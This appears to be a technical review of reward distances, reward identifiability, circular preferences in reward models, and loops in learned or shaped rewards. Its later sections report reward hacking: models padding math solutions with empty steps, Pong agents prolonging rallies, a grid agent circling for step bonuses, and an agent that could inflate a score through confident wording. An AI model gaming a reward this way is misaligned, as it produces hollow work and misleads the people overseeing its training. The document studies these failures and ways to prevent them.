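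The STARC distance between two rewards, R₁ and R₂, is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If an agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher return under R₂, its loss under R₁, as a share of the range between the best and worst returns under R₁, is at most a constant times the distance. For at least one such switch, this loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has no upper bound of this kind, and that any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors. Their proofs cover finite sets of states and actions.

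Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Changing how size was measured raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and an unsuitable choice of measure lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

STARC distances can be inaccurate when estimated from samples. In a robot arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a version of it with potential-based shaping. The estimate was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. For the exact opposite of the reward, the estimate was 1.7 and the true distance was 2. Noise seems to have moved both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to tell which of two rewards was closer to the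 original, but not whether either was equivalent to it.

### Missing transitions

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) revises EPIC and DARD for data with many missing transitions. The usual sample version of EPIC divides by the expected number of transitions, so each missing one counts as a reward of 0. In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues repeatedly drew random potentials and calculated EPIC's standard form for one transition. The result should have been the same each time, and it was with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

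SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance) averages over the successors that appear in the data. This average alone would not cancel all of the potential, so the formula includes four more that cancel the rest. In tests that ranged from small grids to StarCraft II and hospital records, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising rewards that came from the same agent.

The improvement requires much more computation. With 1,000 transitions to evaluate and 1,000 samples for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of a million reward evaluations, while SRRD and DARD need a billion. The theoretical case for SRRD also assumes that the sample is missing almost none of the transitions that follow the environment's normal dynamics. It therefore doesn't cover a sample that never reaches part of the state space, and Mirage would still look harmless on such data.

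These gaps matter more when a program optimises the distance instead of only reporting it. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC as an objective to minimise, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) adds an EPIC term to its training loss. An optimiser can make the distance small by matching rewards wherever the sample has data, and the objective does not constrain the loops elsewhere.

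## What do training data fix about a learned reward's loops?

When designers can't write down a reward function, they often train a neural network to output the reward. The network's loop sums then depend on the training data. Enough data of some kinds would determine the reward on every transition, while other kinds leave part of it undetermined no matter how much data there is.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

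In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and looks for a reward that explains the expert's actions. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how actions depend on rewards. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which usually picks the better action but sometimes errs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and any simple behavioural model is partly wrong about people. For instance, most models assume that each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ, but behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

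The other common method is to show people two options and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns their choices into scores. If options x and y have scores R(x) and R(y), the probability that a labeller prefers x is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−[R(x) − R(y)])).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Solving for the scores gives

ln[P/(1 − P)] = R(x) − R(y).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The options can be a chatbot's answers or clips of an agent's behaviour. For clips, the clip's return replaces the score.

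### What unlimited data would determine

In their work on reward ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues ask what a program could learn from unlimited data if experts and labellers behaved exactly as the formulas assume. They assume the transition probabilities and the noise level are known. A trajectory is an endless run through the task, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

| Data | What remains open |
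|---|---|
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational expert (Theorem 3.3) | Potential-based terms, and redistribution among an action's random outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories (Theorem 3.9) | Potential-based terms with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards on transitions the agent can't reach |
| Comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards on impossible transitions |

The first row is the earlier result that neither of these changes affects how a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves.

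Shaping with a potential Φ adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of a whole trajectory from s₀. If all starting states have the same potential, shaping adds the same amount to both trajectories in a comparison, so the labeller's preference stays the same. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing trajectories from one with trajectories from the other would reveal the difference.

Fragments determine more because they can be as short as a single transition. Skalse and colleagues also let a labeller compare one transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, so the log-odds that the labeller prefers the transition are proportional to its reward.

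Real labellers don't compare a single step with an empty clip. If all the clips have the same length and stop before the task ends, a constant bonus per step adds the same amount to every clip, so no comparison can detect it. Yet such a bonus can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of limits on clip length for future work.

Labellers' mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the returns. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of 0 or 3 averages 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. Learned values of 0, 1 and 1.5 preserve this order, but under them the gamble averages 0.75, so the agent should refuse it.

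Economists have studied the same ambiguity in models of repeated choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result for noisily rational experts to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). It adds that a reward that depends only on the current state can be determined up to an additive constant if every non-constant potential would favor some actions over others in the same state.

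### Which loop comparisons survive

Shaping with a potential Φ changes the value of repeating any loop through state s forever by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences in value between those loops don't change.

Suppose a patrol robot can leave its dock on either a three-step round that earns 1 per step or a two-step round that earns 0.9 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The learned reward differs from the intended one by a potential of 10 at the dock and 0 everywhere else.

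| | Three-step round | Two-step round |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rewards | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Learned rewards | −9, 1, 10 | −9.1, 9.9 |
| Intended value of repeating for ever | 10 | 9 |
| Learned value of repeating for ever | 0 | −1 |

The three-step round is still better by 1, and the robot's best policy is the same. A designer who looked only at single transitions might miss this and think that the network had learned to penalize the robot for leaving its dock.

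The comparison works only for loops that share a state, because the potential can shift loops through other states by a different amount. Whole-trajectory comparisons force all starting states to have the same potential, so loops through different starting states can be compared too.

A designer who knows the intended reward on a test task can subtract it from the learned reward and apply the discounted loop test to the difference. With ideal comparison data, the difference would pass. If it fails, there was too little data or the labellers didn't behave as the formula assumes.

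For a reward learned from demonstrations, the designer should again test each action's average reward, because demonstrations don't determine how that average is divided among the action's possible outcomes. In the earlier coin-flip task, a network could learn 5,000 for heads and −5,000 for tails even if the intended reward for both was 0. Comparisons of whole trajectories would rule out those numbers, because the labeller judges runs in which the coin has already landed.

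### When the environment changes

As the biased coin example showed, an action's average reward is reliable only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in a simulator where "go north" always works. The data don't constrain the reward for trying to go north and slipping east, so the network might output 1,000 for it. If the robot slips on 1% of attempts on a real floor, each attempt to go north gets about 10 too much reward on average. A round trip whose rewards summed to zero in the simulator now yields about 10 on average.

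By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, loops through actions whose probabilities change can have any sums, however well the reward fits the demonstrations.

Ideal comparisons protect against part of this. They determine the reward for each outcome separately, apart from a potential, so changing the odds of outcomes that were already possible does no harm. They wouldn't help with the slip, because it never happened in the simulator. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

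### Loops among the answers

Comparisons of a language model's answers form a separate graph. Its points are finished answers to the same prompt, not the stages of writing one. Each arrow is a comparison, and its number is the log-odds that labellers prefer one answer to the other.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each comparison are the difference between two answers' scores. This is the undiscounted potential condition, with the score as the potential. One score per answer can therefore reproduce the comparison probabilities exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every signed loop. If labellers compare every pair, checking triangles is enough. The comparisons between one answer and all the others form a spanning tree, and each remaining comparison closes a triangle with two of them, so ten answers need 36 checks.

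Many training sets contain no triangles. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that labellers typically compare each answer with just one other, once, so N answers get N/2 comparisons. By contrast, a public chatbot ranking they cite had more than 1.7 million comparisons of only 130 models. With N/2 comparisons, the graph is a set of separate pairs, so labellers' preferences could be circular on every prompt without this appearing in the data. The network can still score new answers because it predicts scores from features that answers share.

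The next table gives three examples with answers A, B and C. The fitted probabilities come from the best Bradley–Terry scores when labellers compare each pair equally often.

| Case | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds | Fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.54 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Ordered | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.39 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.18 |
| Ordered but misranked | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 0.39, 0.79, 0.29 |

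In the circular case, each preference has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Nothing distinguishes the three answers, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

In the second case most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the preferences aren't circular, but no set of scores can match all three percentages. Score differences that give 60% for A over B and 60% for B over C imply only 69% for A over C, while the true figure is 90%. The best-fitting scores put A, B and C in the right order but get all three percentages wrong.

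*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes the family of cases to which the third case belongs. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on the same formula. A narrowly beats both B and C, but B beats C by a wide margin. The fitted scores reproduce each answer's overall win rate, which is 55% for A and 70% for B, so B gets the higher score even though most labellers prefer A to B.

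The size of the sum doesn't show whether the preferences are circular, since the third case has a larger sum than the first, but it does limit how well any scores can fit. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) defines the triangle defect as the largest absolute value of any triangle sum. Every set of scores gets at least one pair's log-odds wrong by a third of the defect or more, but some set keeps every error within the full defect. With a defect of 0.3, for example, some set of scores would predict a probability between 43% and 57% for every pair on which labellers are evenly split.

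A misfit can also come from the labellers' attention instead of their values. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention vary from pair to pair and allows labellers to have default choices that don't depend on reward. With suitable defaults, any rewards can fit the comparison probabilities. If attention varies but there are no defaults, the two ordered cases fit exactly, with A scored above B and B above C. The circular case still doesn't fit, because no scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The ideal results for comparisons depend heavily on the assumption that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

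### How often preferences are circular

Groups can have circular preferences even if none of their members do. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies how likely such cycles are. It requires only that the scores put the majority's choice first in every pair, whatever the exact probabilities. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. For three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings in a population produce a cycle.

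The probability grows quickly with the number of answers. If at least three labellers each rank n answers independently and at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. With three labellers, a short calculation shows why. There are 6³ = 216 ways for them to rank three answers, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, each with its own independent chance. The probability that at least one group has a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers it is over 99%.

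Random rankings are an extreme assumption, because they imply that no answer is better than any other. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound when some answers tend to rank higher, as long as the weights describing this tendency stay between fixed limits. The constants in that bound depend on those limits and on the number of labellers. Real answers range from excellent to useless, so we can infer little from the theorem about how many answers it takes before a cycle becomes likely in practice.

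A cycle can also leave out the best answer. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. But under the same assumptions, the chance that any answer beats all the others falls towards zero as answers are added, so the cycles can't be dismissed as involving only weaker answers.

AI judges, which increasingly replace human labellers, also make circular choices. In tests on long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates partly reflect chance. In the ordered case with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, one label per pair would give a circular result 18% of the time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge who picked a new random ranking on every run would never contradict itself within a run, so they recommend measuring agreement between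 runs as well as counting circular triples.

To separate structure from chance, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items many times, with different wordings and in both orders. If choices came from one score per item plus independent noise, an item A that usually beats B would beat C at least as often as B does. The third case in the table breaks this rule. The models broke it far more often than chance would explain, even when wording and order were held fixed.

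For many of the models, a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models contain several systems of values. The evidence for this is mixed, because some models also needed several rankings to compare the half-lives of isotopes, a question with one right answer. Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of 4.5 rankings for half-lives but only 2.8 for moral dilemmas.

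### Adding a circular part to the model

A reward model can represent cycles if it gives each answer a vector v as well as a score r. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, set the log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j to

r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀWv(j),

where W is a matrix whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. The last term therefore changes sign when i and j trade places, as log-odds must. With two-dimensional vectors of length 1, it is a constant times the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors 120 degrees apart and a constant of 0.98 reproduce the circular case exactly, with each answer beating the next 70% of the time.

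Huang and colleagues compared this hybrid with plain scores and with a model that has only the vector term. The average accuracies on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model picks out good answers from sets of candidates, were as follows.

| Base model | Scores only | Best vector-only model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

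The hybrid beat the better of the two alternatives by 1.23 points on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger. These gains are weak evidence that it captures circular preferences, because the benchmark doesn't require a cycle. Scoring each answer perfectly would be enough to pick out the good ones. Small design changes also shifted accuracy by similar amounts. Removing the requirement that the vectors have length 1 lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.97 points with two-dimensional vectors but raised it by 0.58 with four-dimensional ones.

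Training also did not separate the two parts cleanly. In theory, the vectors should average to zero, so that the vector term contains no overall ranking. In a trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector term may have absorbed some of the ranking. But the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the vector-only models on artificial data built to contain a cycle of three answers and a fourth that beats them all.

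### The case for a single score

Often a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough to pick the best of several candidates, because any change to the scores that keeps the order also keeps the winner. The misfit in the second case of the table would then do no harm. It matters more when training uses the sizes of the scores. The usual method rewards a language model for high scores but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^R, where R is the answer's score. If one answer scores 1 higher than another, its relative probability rises 2.7 times, and if it scores 2 higher, 7.4 times.

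When the triangle defect is small, score-based training is also close to two methods that Koriyama and Liang study, both of which handle circular preferences. Nash learning treats preferences as a game and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats. Their own method repeatedly moves from the current answer towards answers that people prefer to it. For a small defect, the first step of either method gives nearly the same result as training on each answer's average advantage over the others, and circular preferences start to matter only in the second step. In the circular case with three equally likely answers, both Nash learning and equal scores leave each answer with a probability of one third.

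Some cycles are labelling errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for circular or nearly tied labels. If these contradict a model trained on human-checked examples, the process corrects them or gives them less weight. It reached 93% agreement on objective judgements and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labels alone, but it also used AI labels and a targeted search for similar examples. Chawla and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that a single score may average over different users' preferences, each of which is coherent.

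A single score also can't make a loop of revisions rewarding overall. If an agent's reward for each revision is the change in score, going from A to B to C and back to A gives a total reward of zero. If the reward is instead the log-odds that people prefer the new answer to the old one, the agent in the circular case gets 2.54 for each trip around the loop in the preferred direction, despite ending with the answer it started from.

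## Do agents exploit loops in learned rewards?

Agents have exploited such loops in several experiments. In the clearest cases, language models learned to pad their math solutions with empty steps because a learned reward model gave every step a positive score. Rewarding the change in a score instead of the score itself removes most of the incentive to repeat steps, and several agents built in 2026 train on such rewards. Few of these rewards meet all the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged, and some designers break the conditions on purpose.

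### Endless rallies in Pong

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. These agents played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

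A rally like this doesn't prove that the learned reward had a positive loop sum. A Pong player gains 1 for winning a point and loses 1 for losing one, so a rally that returns to the same position has a base sum of zero. Suppose the reward model had learned the penalty for losing a point but not the reward for winning one. The rally would still sum to zero, and the agent would have no reason to end it. The learned reward would be 1 too low over the loop that wins a point and returns to the next serve. Adding up the learned reward over one cycle of the rally would show which explanation is right.

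Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, froze trained reward models and used them to train new agents. In some games the agents raised the learned reward without a matching rise in the true score. In both studies, collecting new human comparisons during training helped, because people could then mark down whatever the agent had started to do.

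### Paying for every step of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution for correctness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores help a language model learn mathematics by reinforcement. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the MATH collection of hard problems. The base reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Runs that added a process reward model's score after every step ended with lower accuracy than runs with the base reward alone, and their solutions grew much longer and had many more steps.

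One problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps were single words or an emoji and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution's return was 146.42. Because every score is positive, even a poor extra step raises the return.

Gao and colleagues then tested the reward model without training anything on it. They took correct solutions and either added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step from the middle. The padded versions received much higher total rewards than the originals, and a length penalty did not remove this advantage. A repeated step adds no new mathematics, so if we treat the texts before and after it as the same state, the repetition is a loop with a positive sum.

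Later surveys also describe models that pad their reasoning, as well as models that cut it too short. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites three studies in which trained models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or used extremely few, without getting more answers right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and overly short reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without serving its purpose. These surveys repeat existing reports, so they don't show how often the problem arises in training.

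### Clipping the scores or paying the difference

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One of them, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, the step "Understand pattern" would earn 0 instead of 0.98, and a one-word step that scored 0.12 would earn −0.78. Extra steps therefore can't raise the return. But a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward, so clipping may encourage the overly short solutions that the surveys mention.

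The Delta method rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. It drops the reward for the last step, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. Suppose four successive scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The scores add up to 3. The changes are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3, the last score minus the first. The middle scores cancel, and they would also cancel if each score were subtracted from the one before it. Ten more steps that each score 0.9 would add 9 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

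The scores at the ends of the chain don't cancel, so the method doesn't protect against errors in them. A token reward is harmless only if every finished text gets the same total, but here two wrong solutions can get different totals because one has a more convincing step at the end of the chain. The method does limit the damage, because if scores lie between 0 and 1, the differences can't add up to more than 1 or less than −1. Multiplying the differences by a weight below one half therefore guarantees that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

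In tests on padded solutions, both methods reduced the reward for repetition. They also made training more stable for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on an easier set of school problems. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) instead changes how training uses the scores. It credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, so adding another good step doesn't increase the credit.

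### Progress rewards for agents that use computers

An agent that edits files or browses the web can return to an earlier state, for instance by undoing an edit, so it can go through real loops while being rewarded for progress.

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,170 long computer tasks, such as repairing a damaged sales database. A program generates each task from a complete solution that the agent never sees. After every turn, another program compares the agent's files with that solution and calculates a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Work on one part counts only to the extent that the parts it depends on are correct. The agent's reward is 0.25 times each change in Φ, plus 1 if its final submission passes a strict test.

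With γ = 1, this is a true potential difference. Damaging finished work reduces the reward, and the sum over any series of edits that restores the files is zero. But Hu and colleagues deliberately break the end-state condition by keeping the final potential, so a run's total is its success reward plus 0.25 times its final Φ.

They let the final potential vary between runs because the agent learns from differences in reward between several runs at the same task. If every run fails, the success reward is the same for all of them and the agent learns nothing from it. With a 5% chance of success and eight runs in a group, that happens 66% of the time. A final potential of zero would give every run the same shaping total, so the agent would still learn nothing from those groups. In 24 groups of eight runs on one kind of task, no run earned the success reward, but the final progress score varied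 within every group.

The drawback is that the objective changes. A run that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so no failure beats a success. The ranking of policies can still change, because policies succeed only some of the time. Suppose a cautious policy passes 10% of the time and its failures reach an average Φ of 0.9, while a bolder policy passes 25% of the time and its failures have a Φ of 0. The cautious policy earns 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33 on average and the bolder one 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31, so training favours the policy that succeeds less often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

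The experiment tested the reward on 18 tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model. With five attempts per task, the model trained on changes in Φ fully solved two tasks (11%) at least once, while a model trained on success alone solved one (6%). Their average partial scores were 0.29 and 0.25. A third model earned Φ itself on every turn, which rewards it for standing still once Φ is high. It also averaged 0.29, but its runs were longer and more often reached the text limit before the agent submitted anything. Its training also credited each turn only with that turn's own reward, so the test doesn't show which of these two differences made the runs longer.

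*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes its progress score from a general-purpose AI model without further training. For each task, it uses a list of milestones drawn from one successful example, and the model estimates which milestone the agent has reached. These estimates were right 87% of the time on simulated household tasks and 70% of the time on simulated science experiments. Each step earns γΦ(next) − Φ(current), so the agent loses reward when it slips back. The agent keeps the potential of its final state, and the method adds up future rewards using a discount factor smaller than γ.

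Zhao and colleagues deliberately use a smaller discount to keep the middle potentials from canceling, so that the return distinguishes episodes that end the same way but make progress at different times. They acknowledge that the result is no longer policy-invariant. Across three language models and two environments, success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with training on outcomes alone, averaged over three runs. The outcome-only method gave every step of an episode the same credit, so the comparison doesn't show whether preventing the cancellation helped.

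MiRA, a method for training web-browsing agents, rewards progress as estimated by a network that its designers also train (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). The reward is a constant times P(next) − P(current), where P is the network's estimate of progress. A fall in P would reduce the agent's reward, but the network's training labels rise steadily from one subgoal to the next and never fall, so it has no labelled examples of lost progress to teach it when P should fall. The formula omits the discount factor γ, although the returns use it, and doesn't set the final potential to zero. The network also keeps changing as the agent trains.

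Nobody knows the true potential of a web page, so Wang and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee to get a signal the agent can learn from. With MiRA, the success rate of the Gemma3-12B model rose from 6.4% to 43.0% on a standard set of web tasks, compared with 38.4% for the best earlier open model. Training also used new tasks chosen according to the agent's failures, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the progress reward.

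### Potentials for robot arms

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* follows the theory more closely. Its method, VLM-PBRS, uses a small AI model to pick which of two camera images is closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these choices, and the score serves as the potential, which is set to zero at the end of each episode, as the theory requires.

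The comparison method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score directly to the success reward. In five simulated tasks, with five runs each, shaping with the potential always beat the success reward alone. Adding the score directly helped with opening a window and opening a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn a burner knob and flip a light switch.

Many of the labels were wrong. The AI model chose the right image 59% of the time in the button task and 48% of the time in a drawer task. Always choosing the same position in the drawer task would have been right 49.5% of the time. To test how much wrong labels matter, the researchers replaced the AI model with a program whose error rate they could set. In a door-opening task, agents still learned to earn the true reward when every label was wrong, as the theory predicts.

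### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write a reward function as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this for several small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

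With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternates a step with a turn forever earns 0.02/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1. A larger circle needs fewer turns per step and earns up to 2. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode. The generated functions are not potential-based, and they do not penalize the agent for undoing its progress.

Over ten runs in this grid world, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 58.3% with the language model's first function. The standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points because some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When the language model could revise its function after seeing the results of short training runs, the success rate rose to 97.6%. In another grid world, where the agent had to avoid lava, the first functions lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

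Wang and colleagues' revision process warns of reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This is a rough substitute for a loop check, because an agent halfway through learning a harmless reward can also trigger it. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised success in one task from 71% to 100%, and the researchers suspect false alarms were the reason. Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from describing common mistakes in the prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt included the same advice, none of six comparisons showed a statistically significant gain from revision after correction for multiple tests.

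The table compares the five kinds of reward with the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged.

| Reward | Potential difference with the right discount? | Zero potential at the end? | Does regress cost reward? | Potential fixed during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEV | Yes | No, on purpose | Yes | Yes |
| World Potential Model | No, on purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| MiRA | No | No | Only if the learned score falls | No |
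| VLM-PBRS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code written by a language model | No | No potential | Not in general | No potential |

Designers can avoid all these conditions by rewarding only the final result. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that decides when a language model should search, draft, check, revise or submit its work. They prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy, since the controller may then check work that doesn't need it, so they rewarded only the quality of the finished work. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on a set of customer-service tasks. The same scoring procedure supplied the training reward and the test results, so the test can't reveal faults in the scoring.

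### When the discounts don't match

Potential differences cancel only if the agent adds up its rewards with the same discount that appears in the formula. Suppose the formula uses γ and the agent uses a smaller discount β. We can split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − β)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for an agent with discount β. The rest is an extra reward for every step that ends in a high-potential state, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

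The World Potential Model has a mismatch of this kind. As an invented example, suppose γ = 1 and β = 0.5. One route takes the agent to a potential of 0.8 in one step, then makes no further progress. The other makes no progress for five steps and succeeds on the sixth, which earns 1 for success and 1 for the rise in potential. The dead end is worth 0.8, while the successful route is worth 0.5⁵ × 2 ≈ 0.06. With β = 1, the values would be 0.8 and 2, so the agent would choose the successful route. The distortion weakens as β gets closer to γ.

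MiRA has a small mismatch in its formula and a larger one in how it credits actions. Part of the credit for an action is its immediate reward plus an estimate of the agent's chance of success afterwards. That estimate leaves out future shaping rewards. If an action raises the progress score by 0.2 and the next action always lowers it by 0.2, this part of the credit still favours the first action because it counts the gain but not the later loss.

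Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, measured this effect in a task small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. The agent has to guess a hidden answer. Before guessing, it can use tools that return noisy clues, deciding after each clue whether to get another. A scoring rule rewards the agent for the progress each clue brings, minus a penalty for using the tool. The researchers varied how much later scores counted towards the credit for an earlier action.

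When later scores counted for nothing, the trained models chose as if they looked only one step ahead. If later scores count in full, their expected total equals the expected final result plus a constant the agent can't affect, so the best choices are the same as under the final reward. The models' choices went from short-sighted to nearly optimal as the credit discount, which sets how much later scores count, rose from 0.5 to 0.7. On test cases where short-sighted and optimal choices differed, the reward stopped favouring any wrong choice at a discount between 0.90 and 0.95. In a separate control, potential-based shaping also kept the models close to the best policy.

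Wu and colleagues trained five models for each condition and found the same contrast between final and one-step rewards in a pretrained language model. This is good evidence that rewarding progress is safe only if the agent also counts later losses. They wrote their scoring rule by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how errors in a learned score would change the result.

### Potentials that change, and scores that depend on wording

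When a potential changes during training, the shaping reward must use each state's value from the moment the agent arrived, a rule designers can easily break. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 0.5, earning 0.5. Before it leaves, an update lowers the second potential to 0.3. If the system calculates the next reward with the new value, the agent loses only 0.3 by going back, so it gains 0.2 from the loop. Subtracting the old value of 0.5 would bring the sum to zero.

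Designers can also avoid this by updating the potential only between episodes. But many learning methods reuse stored transitions, which may contain shaping rewards from different versions of the potential, so VLM-PBRS recalculates all stored rewards after each update. The agent's value estimates still lag behind, and the researchers warn that frequent changes may slow learning.

Rewards for language agents have a further weakness when the score depends on a written record of the situation instead of the situation itself. The World Potential Model scores a record that can include the agent's own reasoning. If an agent could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.7 by describing the same work more confidently, it would earn 0.2 without improving the work. Rewarding only changes in the score stops the agent from earning that 0.2 again with the same description. Setting the final potential to zero would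 take the 0.2 back at the end, but the World Potential Model keeps the final potential. TEV avoids this weakness because its score depends only on the agent's files.

The order of the inputs can matter as much as the wording. In four of the robot tasks, the AI model that compared images chose the second image in 81% to 94% of cases, although the researchers showed every pair in both orders. If a designer always showed the model the old image first and rewarded the agent whenever the model chose the new one, the agent would earn reward for most movements, including moving somewhere and then moving back. VLM-PBRS avoids this by sampling the pairs in random order and fitting one score to each image.

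### Measuring the loop sums of a learned reward

These studies mostly judge a reward by how agents behave after training on it. Gao and colleagues come closest to measuring a learned reward model's loop sums directly. They compare the reward for a solution with the reward for the same solution plus useless steps. Their test covers only the repetitions they thought of, and it depends on treating different texts as the same stage of the work.

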